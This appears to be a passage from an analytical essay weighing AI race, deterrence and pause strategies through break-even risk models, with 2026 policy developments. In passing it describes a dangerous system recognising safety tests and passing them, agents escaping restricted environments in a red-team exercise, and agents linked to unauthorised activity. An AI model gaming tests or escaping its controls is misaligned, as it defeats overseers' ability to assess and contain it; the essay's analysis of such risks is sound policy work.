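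If the government lost control of its AI, the result could be ruin for everyone. If it merely failed to keep its lead, it would face a rival that had started its own crash programme and had less reason to cooperate than before. Even success might be bad, since an American dictatorship with superintelligence could last as long as the foreign one that Aschenbrenner fears. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war, loss of control and permanent bad government as high under this plan, and the risk of misuse by terrorists as low.

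A project is less dangerous if its leaders can stop it. Barnett and Scher ask how leaders could recognise that their strategy had become too risky and change course. The exit rule from the railway example would be much harder to follow here, because the leaders would have spent years telling the public that second place meant defeat.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a situation in which each country knows that its rivals will sabotage any project that could give it a decisive advantage. The threat of sabotage alone might keep progress slow.

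In Tan's model, such a threat would act like private liability, because the penalty would fall only on the player that tried to lead, but it would not require a court. With V at 50, leading was worth 30 more than following, so the expected penalty would have to exceed 30 to deter a player from leading. The threat would also make holding back safer, since a country that could stop its rival's project would no longer have to stay ahead of it.

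This works only if countries can see what their rivals are building and can reliably interfere with it. Barnett and Scher think countries can probably do both while training the most capable systems takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. A project must also be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing its AI, but not so secure that a rival government can't watch and disrupt it.

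The threat must also be believable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war if it saw that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Deterrence could therefore be too weak early on, when sabotage would be relatively safe, and become believable only when the crisis was most dangerous.

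If a country carries out its threat to sabotage a rival's AI project and succeeds, it gains time. But the rival still has its researchers and will probably rebuild in secret with better protection, which makes the next threat less believable. If the sabotage fails, the rival may retaliate and still have its AI project. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. A failed deterrent may be easier to recover from than a failed race to superintelligence, but only if the fighting stops short of a nuclear exchange.

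Deterrence also has to keep working. Suppose humanity has a 40% chance of a good outcome if the two countries race. If deterrence holds until they reach an agreement, the chance rises to 70%, and if it breaks down into war, the chance falls to 20%. Relying on deterrence is then better than racing only if it has more than a 40% chance of holding until the agreement. If it has a 90% chance of holding in any one year, it has a 43% chance of lasting eight years and a 39% chance of lasting nine, so it is worth relying on only if the countries can reach an agreement within eight years. Countries that rely on deterrence therefore need to work toward a verifiable agreement while it still holds.

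## How much risk would justify launching superintelligence

Countries that reached a verifiable agreement would still have to decide how safe superintelligence must be before anyone launches it. Under one 2026 model, launching at once is justified even if there is almost a 97% chance that everyone dies, while under another from the same year the highest acceptable chance is 0.28%. Both figures follow from the break-even formula, with different values for the default and for success.

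### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He measures the outcomes in years of life for people who are already alive. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that new medicine will keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

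(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97%. Here S is 1,400, B is 40 and F is 0, which means the launch needs only about a 3% chance of success. If success extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The tolerable risk of 97% doesn't depend much on being sure about the medicine. If a successful launch had only a one in ten chance of bringing 1,400 years, and otherwise brought 60, it would bring 194 years on average, and the tolerable risk would still be 79%.

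The acceptable level of risk depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of existing people. An impersonal perspective would also count people who might be born later, but he leaves that for future work. On the person-affecting view, human extinction is bad because eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse.

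### What waiting does to the 97%

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. The average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. This is nearly the same as the earlier rule for when to stop waiting, h / (g + h), with an ordinary person's chance of dying as the hazard.

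The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the middle column follows from the formula.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

A 97% risk is therefore tolerable only if nobody can make the launch safer. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people who care only about their own life expectancy should wait until the risk is below 20%. That would take 9.4 years, during which about a fifth of those now alive would die, so they shouldn't wait for the risk to fall to 1%.

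Bostrom then adds three complications, one on top of another. The first column of figures below gives the highest tolerable risk if the choice is now or never. The last two columns assume the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

| What the model includes | Now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
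| Life twice as good after success | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Risk aversion | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting, which gives less weight to a year of life the further off it is, cuts the now-or-never figure by more than half. At a rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Success is then less than twice as good as the default, compared with 35 times as good without discounting.

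Making life after a successful launch better raises the acceptable risk, but only up to a point. If life became a thousand times better instead of twice as good, people should still wait until the risk fell to about 34%. They would lose more with each year of delay, but they would also lose more if the launch failed, because they would never get that better life.

Bostrom models risk aversion with a typical coefficient from health economics, 0.26, under which doubling a person's remaining years makes them only about 1.7 times as valuable. He concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results. That is true at 0.26, but with stronger aversion, at a coefficient of 0.9, the highest tolerable risk in a now-or-never choice would fall from 61% to about 12%.

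The default can change too. If people became confident that medicine could reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, since most people now alive could expect to live that long. Critics say he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely such progress is. They have a point, because anyone who expects good anti-ageing drugs by 2050 should start with a much higher value for B.

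### Pausing with the finished system

The discussion so far has assumed that research makes superintelligence safer at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks progress would instead come in a burst once developers had a system capable of AGI, because researchers could then probe the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work, rather than study only its weaker predecessors. He assumes a few weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the old pace, and very little after that.

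Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years between building the system and deploying it widely. It can even be worth reaching AGI sooner so that researchers can begin the productive period earlier. In one scenario where AGI would take five years by default, the best plan at some levels of risk is to launch after only 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

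This advice is less secure than the simpler results because it relies on a burst of safety progress that nobody has measured. The model also puts the whole risk of an AI catastrophe at the moment of launch, which leaves out the chance that a system escapes or is stolen while developers are still studying it. If each month with a finished but undeployed system added risk, reaching that stage early would be less attractive. The developer would also need a large enough lead to pause before launch, and Bostrom describes current leads as a small number of months.

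His last model adds safety tests. When AGI becomes available, the chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers run a test each time they cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time, and one with a 95% risk fails 95% of the time.

Ignoring the safety work done in the meantime, one such test lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20% if the system passes and raises it to about 80% if the system fails. The best policy is then for developers to launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing, rather than to launch on a fixed date. Bostrom finds that this leads to a short delay in most cases.

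The tests can separate terrible systems from passable ones but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They may also be unrealistically good, because the chance of passing is assumed to depend only on how dangerous the system is, whereas a dangerous system that recognised the test could pass every time. Bostrom notes that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

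### Growth against extinction

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that if it also takes over the most important decisions, the economy could grow as fast as computing hardware accumulates, perhaps 30% a year instead of the historical 1.75%. In their simplest scenario that includes extinction risk, the AI either serves human interests forever or has the wrong goals and kills everyone at once.

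The planner values consumption, C, which they measure in multiples of what people need to survive:

u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

The number θ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Extinction is worth zero. Adding up the discounted value of the whole future gives W₀ without the AI takeover and W₁ with a successful one. The planner should accept a risk p if

(1 − p)W₁ > W₀

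so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁. Bostrom's 97% is 1 − 40/1,400, the same expression with years of life in place of economic welfare.

With θ at 1.5, growth at 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 0.28%. (The article's text gives 0.0028%, but its table and formulas give 0.28%.) With θ at 1, where value rises with the logarithm of consumption, the limit is 45%. With θ at 0.7, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, because growth then makes the future infinitely valuable.

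The answer changes so abruptly because when θ is above 1, value has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. When θ is 1.5, the ceiling is 2. People already close to the ceiling have almost nothing to gain from growth, but can still lose everything.

How close people already are to the greatest possible value depends on how rich they are today. The 0.28% figure fits the formulas only if people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which would put them at 99.5% of that value. But 47,000 looks more like a yearly income in dollars than a multiple of what a person needs to survive. Less extreme assumptions give very different results.

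| Consumption today, in multiples of subsistence | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 64% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 77% | 20% | 5% |

If people consume ten times what they need to survive, which seems closer to the world average, the same planner should accept a 20% risk. Curvature does matter, but the claim that a planner with realistic preferences would tolerate almost no risk is unsound.

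Growiec and Prettner also work out how late certain extinction would have to come for the planner to accept it. With θ at 1.5 and the other assumptions unchanged, the minimum is 196 years after the takeover. This restates the earlier 0.28%, because at a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens after 196 years makes up about 0.28% of the value of a steady future. With θ at 1, the planner would accept certain extinction after only 42 years. Few people who care about humanity's survival would agree to that, which is a reason to distrust the discount rate as well as the curvature.

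Economists estimate θ from how people spread their spending over time and how they treat ordinary financial risks. Growiec and Prettner admit that it isn't obvious that the same value applies to how much risk of extinction people would accept, and call this uncharted territory.

The economist Charles Jones had studied the same trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and society chooses how long to run it before switching it off for good. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year. Society should stop when that ratio reaches ten, because 10% growth then no longer makes up for a 1% risk of death.

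With logarithmic utility, people should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them about 55 times richer but exposes them to a one in three chance of extinction. With θ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk of extinction is about 4%. As people get richer, they value another year of life more and another dollar less.

If AI can also prevent deaths, people in Jones's model should tolerate a much greater risk, as Bostrom notes in reviewing this work. They are then risking their lives to live longer rather than to get richer, so it no longer matters how little they value extra money. Probably the most important difference between Bostrom's model and Growiec and Prettner's is that superintelligence cures ageing in Bostrom's and makes people richer in theirs.

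### Whose future is at stake

The two models also make different assumptions about what happens if nobody launches. Growiec and Prettner's planner looks after humanity as a whole, which survives forever and keeps getting richer. Individual deaths don't count as losses, since other people take their place. In Bostrom's model, everyone now alive eventually dies, and the calculation doesn't count the people who would replace them. So W₀ is close to W₁ in Growiec and Prettner's cautious case, while Bostrom's 40 is a tiny fraction of his 1,400.

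One can connect the two views by giving some weight to future generations. Suppose the survival of humanity is worth V extra years to each person now alive, and humanity will survive if nobody launches. The break-even probability of success is then

(40 + V) / (1,400 + V)

Let V be the value people place on humanity's future, measured in extra years of their own lives. If V is zero, the chance of success must be at least 3% to justify launching. If V is about 1,400 years, which is roughly how long each of them would live if the launch succeeded, the required chance is 51%. It reaches 99% only if V is about 135,000 years, or 96 times that lifespan. Some people do think future generations matter that much, since there could be so many of them.

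Even when the aim is to protect future generations, the acceptable risk depends on how likely humanity is to survive without superintelligence. If that chance is only 50%, and a successful launch would make survival certain, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should launch if the chance of success is above 50%. Someone who demands 99% on behalf of future generations is therefore assuming that those generations are about 99% safe without superintelligence, or that humanity can wait for better odds.

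Whoever decides whether to launch a superintelligence can usually wait. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) calls any estimate of how much risk to accept very speculative, but was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. A selfish actor should accept more risk, because the actor's own chance of dying each year is higher than humanity's chance of going extinct.

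When waiting is possible, that difference in hazard accounts for most of the gap between the two perspectives. If research cuts the risk of launching by 10% a year, Bostrom's average person should launch once the risk falls to 19%. Replacing that person's 2.5% yearly chance of death with a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction lowers the threshold to 1%, as in the earlier model. The two thresholds are still far apart, but both are well below 97%, and someone holding either perspective would refuse to launch today if they thought it had a 30% chance of killing everyone. In an earlier paper (2003), Bostrom argued that from the impersonal perspective even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

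Neither 2026 model allows for a failure worse than death, although a superintelligence controlled by a cruel dictator might keep people alive and miserable. If failure brought 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, F would be −1,400, and Bostrom's now-or-never model would require a 51% chance of success instead of 3%.

### Who may accept the gamble

Unlike a patient who chooses dangerous surgery, whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, and the people affected have different interests. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone who expects to live another ten years should favour launching at a risk of about 48%, but someone who expects another sixty should favour launching at 13%. He acknowledges this conflict and adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick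 and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and looks almost entirely at their well-being, though most people also have preferences about other things. Häggström is alive today and cares about future generations, but the model leaves that preference out. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than name a figure. He rejects overruling them on the grounds that they don't understand their own interests, which he considers paternalistic.

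Häggström also thinks the caveats let Bostrom avoid responsibility. If critics attack the reckless conclusions, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström replies that an author is responsible for which perspective he publishes first, especially if a disaster might come before he publishes the other one.

Bostrom answered similar complaints in the discussion published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view was correct, or that he endorsed it all things considered. It might be one part of a more plausible view, and he thinks that if ethics is complicated, it helps to study one part at a time. He agreed that people care about their children, which favours waiting, but said they also care about their parents, which favours hurrying. He conceded that accounting for a wish that the world not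 end would require the other analysis, which he had set aside.

The reply about children and parents holds only for relatives who are alive now. A woman of 30 who hopes to have grandchildren has a stake in people who don't exist yet, and she has no equivalent stake in the dead.

Another reader pointed to a footnote where Bostrom says that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A 97% chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the gamble is worse than the certain killing, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

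Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These distinctions are reasonable, but the objection still shows that life expectancy alone is a poor guide to what one may do to other people. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is also a weaker defense for a developer who knowingly launches a system with a high chance of killing everyone.

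Häggström mainly demands consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but considers agreement from a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum for the most momentous act in history. Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, which Häggström calls a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset".

A commenter in the discussion objected that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a social planner instead of the patient. Bostrom denied this. He replied that other people can analyse a patient's options to help her make the final choice, and that one can likewise study the effects of launching superintelligence without deciding who should have the last word. He also expects the deciding process to be neither morally ideal nor as legitimate as it could be, so the practical question is how people might nudge it.

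This answers the charge that his method assumes a planner, but not the question of who may decide. A person can use a high break-even risk to decide how to vote, but a company may not take that risk on behalf of others without their permission, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient because the odds are good. Growiec and Prettner also worry about who decides. They expect a few political leaders or chief executives to make the choice, and think such people may be unusually willing to take existential risks.

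A majority vote would be much better than that, but future generations can't vote, and a dying minority might fairly say that nobody asked for their consent to the delay. People also disagree about how large the risk is, so a vote would need to settle that as well as how much risk they were willing to bear.

### Thresholds in practice

AI companies have to make smaller decisions long before anyone launches superintelligence. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, compares two ways of setting limits in advance. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable risk. One might require, for example, that a model not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold specifies what a model must not be able to do, at least without additional safeguards.

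"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to the harm people want to avoid. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle a decision. The paper therefore recommends that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. It recommends that regulators also explore risk thresholds, since regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. If estimates improve, the paper says, risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part.

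Model error supports this advice, especially when the threshold is low. If a serious flaw in the safety analysis would again mean a 50% chance of catastrophe, a 19% threshold allows up to a 38% chance of such a flaw, while a 0.28% threshold allows only 0.56%. Hardly any analysis of a new technology is that reliable, and nobody could check a company's claim to have met the lower threshold.

Capability thresholds have a drawback, though. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon doesn't measure what people gain from the model or what they would use instead. Whoever sets the threshold has to consider what would happen without the model, and revisit the threshold when that changes.

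Suppose a company plans to release a new model next month, but in internal tests the model doesn't reliably stay within the scope that the company has authorised. Shelving the release is easy to defend with the break-even formula. The company can go on offering the previous model, so it gains only modestly from releasing a somewhat better one, and it can release the new model later if engineers fix the problem. But a public release is hard to take back once people have misused the model or it has done damage on its own, and the loss could be large. The company therefore needs high confidence that the release will go well, and the test results are a reason to doubt that it will.

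A company's caution about a product update wouldn't show how it would decide whether to launch superintelligence. The gain from superintelligence might be enormous and a rival might be close behind, so a company that is careful about updates could still accept a large risk if it thought the gain was worth it.

Regulators could also ask developers for a safety case before a frontier training run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Engineers already write them for systems such as nuclear plants. Asking for one before training continues, and not only before release, makes sense if a model can do harm while its developers are still building and testing it. Bostrom's model of a pause leaves out that possibility.

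The word "enough" in that definition needs a number, or at least a range. Two developers could submit equally careful safety cases, with one developer arguing that the chance of catastrophe is below 10% and the other that it is below 0.1%. Without a threshold, a reviewer couldn't tell whether either case was good enough. A developer that sets its own threshold may choose one that suits its position in the race, as a government that feared for its own survival would. A regulator could set the threshold instead and have independent reviewers look for flaws in the developer's argument. The regulator would then have to say whose lives it was counting and what it expected to happen if the training run stopped.

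## When an attempt to pause AI development is worth the risk of failing

Stopping one country's training runs does little good if a rival continues its own, so most people who want a long pause want an international one. They disagree about how to get it. The researcher Carl Shulman supports agreements between governments to restrain AI companies, but he opposes a pause by the United States alone, which he compares to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China keep theirs.

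Shulman is mainly worried about the end of the race, when a large lead would give a country time to fix problems. A leader that pauses early uses up its lead before that point. He therefore asks campaigners to plan for the possibility that they never get a global agreement, and to be wary of intermediate goals that make an agreement only slightly more likely but leave the world much worse off without one.

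### What a bolder campaign has to achieve

One can turn this warning into a calculation. Imagine a cautious campaign that asks only for an international agreement, and a bold one that also demands an immediate national pause. The cautious campaign leads to a global deal with probability p₀, and the bold one with probability p₁. If there is a deal, the chance of a good future is s. If there is no deal, the chance is f₀ after the cautious campaign and f₁ after the bold one. The bold campaign is better if

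p₁s + (1 − p₁)f₁ > p₀s + (1 − p₀)f₀

which rearranges to

(p₁ − p₀)(s − f₁) > (1 − p₀)(f₀ − f₁)

A bold campaign is a better bet than a cautious one if its expected gain exceeds its expected loss. The gain is the extra chance of a deal, multiplied by how much better a deal is than a failed bold campaign. The loss is the damage the bold campaign does to the fallback, multiplied by the chance that the cautious campaign would have needed that fallback.

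Suppose the cautious campaign has a 10% chance of getting a deal (p₀), and the value of the outcome is 90% with a deal (s), 60% if the cautious campaign fails (f₀) and 50% if the bold one fails (f₁). The cautious campaign's overall value is then 63%, which is about a third of the way from 50% to 90%. By the usual break-even formula, with the cautious campaign as the default, the bold campaign has to raise the chance of a deal above 32.5%. That is more than three times the cautious campaign's chance, even though failure is only ten percentage points worse under the bold campaign.

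The result depends heavily on how well things would go without a deal. The table keeps p₀ at 10% and s at 90%.

| Chance of a good future without a deal, after the cautious campaign | Chance of a deal the bold campaign needs if its failure removes a sixth of that | Chance it needs if its failure removes ten percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61% | 55% |
| 60% | 33% | 33% |
| 20% | 14% | 21% |
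| 10% | 12% | 20% |

Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance without a deal can support a bold campaign that makes a deal only slightly more likely, if its failure would do little harm. If failure would destroy all the remaining hope, the campaign has to double the chance of a deal. Poor prospects without a deal can justify a campaign that is unlikely to succeed, but a pessimist still has to estimate how much of the remaining hope its failure would destroy.

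Some views settle the question whatever p₁ is. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in 2023, thinks the institutions needed to enforce a global one could lead to permanent tyranny. If she is right that even a successful pause would do more harm than good, s is below f₀ and no chance of a deal is high enough to justify the attempt. Holly Elmore, a founder of the campaign group PauseAI, believes that even a pause by one country would make the world safer than no pause. If she is right, and attempts that fall short of a global deal usually lead to such a pause, f₁ is at least as high as f₀ and any increase in the chance of a deal is enough.

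The figure for f₁ is an average over several ways of failing, some much worse than others. These numbers are invented, but they show why the differences matter.

| Result of the bold campaign | Chance of this result | Chance of a good future afterward |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting global deal | 30% | 90% |
| Political defeat | 45% | 58% |
| A pause in one country only | 15% | 40% |
| A global deal that breaks down | 10% | 35% |

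Overall, the bold campaign gives a 62.6% chance of a good future, slightly less than the cautious campaign's 63%. With these figures, campaigners should prefer losing outright to winning a pause in one country.

### Losing the political fight

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres. Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argued that it would probably fail and make the politics of AI worse. Its sympathisers came from the left of the Democratic Party and the populist right of the Republican Party, including Senator Josh Hawley, and ideas that unite those two groups rarely become law. The bill needed votes from moderates, but they could show that they weren't against technology by condemning it. Some Democrats did so within hours, using words such as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht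 fears that careful safety proposals will get caught up in the same fight.

Campaigners often reply that a radical demand makes moderate ones look reasonable. Leicht accepted that this can work for climate policy, where almost any measure that cuts emissions helps. But he saw no moderates asking for a gentler version of the pause. If any borrowed from the campaign, he expected them to take its popular complaints about jobs and technology companies and leave out the risk of catastrophe.

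For a few months he seemed to be right about the bill's prospects. On 1 July, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that a House committee was about to vote on energy legislation for data centres and that a moratorium was not under consideration. Then the November midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

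Ten days after the vote, Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Hawley was urging Republican senators to act before they lost their majority, and that his plans included a moratorium. Leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium the following week, according to News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

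The change was even faster in New Mexico. When four state legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor had promised to pause new large projects on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

So the demand spread beyond the fringes, and Leicht seems to have underestimated it. He was more accurate about what moderates would borrow. In November the Senate passed a bill on data centres by 62 votes to 33, but it would only make the larger ones pay more of the cost of expanding the electricity grid (TechRadar, *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*). Greg Landsman, a Democrat on the House energy committee, wants to combine rules on electricity costs, water use and secrecy agreements in one large bill (Saxena, 2026,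 *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). These are reasonable subjects for legislation, but none of these measures would prevent anyone from losing control of an AI system.

Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants Democrats to start with a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*.

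Neither chamber had passed the moratorium bill by early December. It will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January, though its supporters can introduce it again. The new Congress will be friendlier to them, but the president will be the same, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, or about 60%, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

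None of this shows much of the backlash Leicht predicted, though it is early. It also doesn't show that the campaign for an AI pause succeeded, because many of the voters who turned against data centres were worried about their electricity bills and would probably have been just as worried if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Winning half a pause

Leicht is more afraid that the campaign will succeed in the wrong form. A majority for a pause would have to include people who care mainly about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those groups are larger than the one that fears extinction, so they would decide which details were kept. The result might be a halt to construction without strict export controls, or limits on releasing new models without limits on developing them inside companies. Politicians who wanted a victory before the next presidential primaries could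 pass the domestic part and promise to negotiate a treaty later.

Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the legislators who proposed New Mexico's moratorium, already worries about something like this. She complains that some of the moratorium's new supporters helped bring a 1,400-acre data centre campus to the state, and she suspects them of adopting the idea to dilute it. Another sponsor is more hopeful that they are sincere.

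The theory of second best shows that a partial pause could be worse than none, but whether it would be depends on what happens abroad. Leicht expects chips, money and researchers to move to other countries, probably outside the reach of democratic governments. Even people who want to halt AI development worldwide don't expect much from an American pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A moratorium on data centres would gain less time, since companies could keep training models on the chips they already had.

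The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill tries to deal with foreign competition through strict export controls on chips. Leicht objects that supply chains would move over time and that other countries could pool the chips they already own. He is probably right about a long pause, but export controls might matter more over a year or two. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, although he was defending the administration's own controls.

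Belrose predicted in 2023 that if some Western countries paused AI development and others didn't, the researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, and legal ones would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. The public would argue about when to lift the pause as part of a culture war, and governments that had paused might be tempted to attack those that hadn't.

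No government paused AI development, so nobody can check most of these predictions. But there is later evidence on Belrose's further argument that a pause would limit safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, the leading system at the time. In September 2026, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. Researchers would have learned much less from the same exercise with GPT-4.

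But she thought GPT-4 was already so well aligned with its users' intentions that it was hard to imagine much improvement, and that alignment work was keeping up with AI's growing abilities. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. More capable models gave researchers more to study, but they also did damage that GPT-4 couldn't have done.

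### Whether a lone pause would tighten the race

In a discussion with Shulman, another participant suggested three ways a pause by one country might not bring the race closer. The other country might gain such a large lead that it had more room to be careful than anyone has now. It might feel less pressure to hurry and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in the leader's chips.

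To illustrate the last possibility, suppose China is six months behind and would catch up in six months if the United States stopped. If half of China's progress comes from copying, it would advance at half its former speed and take a year. The world would gain an extra six months, but the United States would still lose its lead. This is roughly Shulman's answer. He thinks copying matters to some extent, but that the gap would still close and most of the delay would come early, when it is worth less. He considers the other two possibilities less likely.

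The same participant proposed imagining that China had credibly paused by itself, and asking how many of the reasons to be glad about it would also apply to an American pause. This is a good test for anyone who assumes that only the other side's pauses help. But if the United States is ahead, an American pause would narrow its lead, while a Chinese pause would widen that lead and give the United States more time.

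In the table of results above, a pause in one country leaves a 40% chance of a good future. If Elmore is right and the figure is 62%, the bold campaign's total rises from 62.6% to 65.9%, above the cautious campaign's 63%. So people who disagree only about this row could still reach different conclusions about the bold campaign.

### When an agreement breaks down

A global agreement could fail if a secret project went ahead inside a country that had signed it. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of inspections, and went on to run a huge secret weapons programme. A country could also leave openly or refuse to join. Leicht thinks a single holdout could wreck the agreement by attracting the investment that everyone else had turned away.

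Scher and colleagues are less worried about small holdouts. They think the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country into joining. They estimate that, without enforcement elsewhere, an agreement between the two would last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. A pause that some countries refused to join would therefore still be useful, but for a limited time.

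An agreement that breaks down could be worse than none, because chips and algorithms may have kept improving in the meantime. Belrose pointed out that the computing power one can buy for a given price had been doubling every two and a half years, enough to quadruple it in five years. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, or by a factor of 243 over five years. If an agreement banned large training runs but did nothing about chips or research, a developer who broke it after five years could get nearly a thousand times as much out of each dollar. AI could then improve suddenly, leaving little time to study each new system before the next.

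That figure is probably too high, since much algorithmic progress depends on the large experiments that the agreement would ban. A five-year pause could also be useful. Scher and colleagues think it might reduce the risk substantially, even if it was too short to solve the whole problem. Whether a broken agreement is worse than none depends on how much safety research people complete before it breaks, and how far everything else has advanced by then.

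### The case for asking now

Elmore thinks advocates make a pause less likely when they describe it as unrealistic. What politicians consider realistic depends partly on what the public demands, so campaigners should ask for everything they want and let others bargain them down. "Pause now" is also a simpler message than "pause at the right moment, if everyone else does". She believes AI is already too dangerous, so governments should pause development first and work out the technical details afterward. She also thinks every developer has a moral duty to stop building dangerous systems, whatever the others do.

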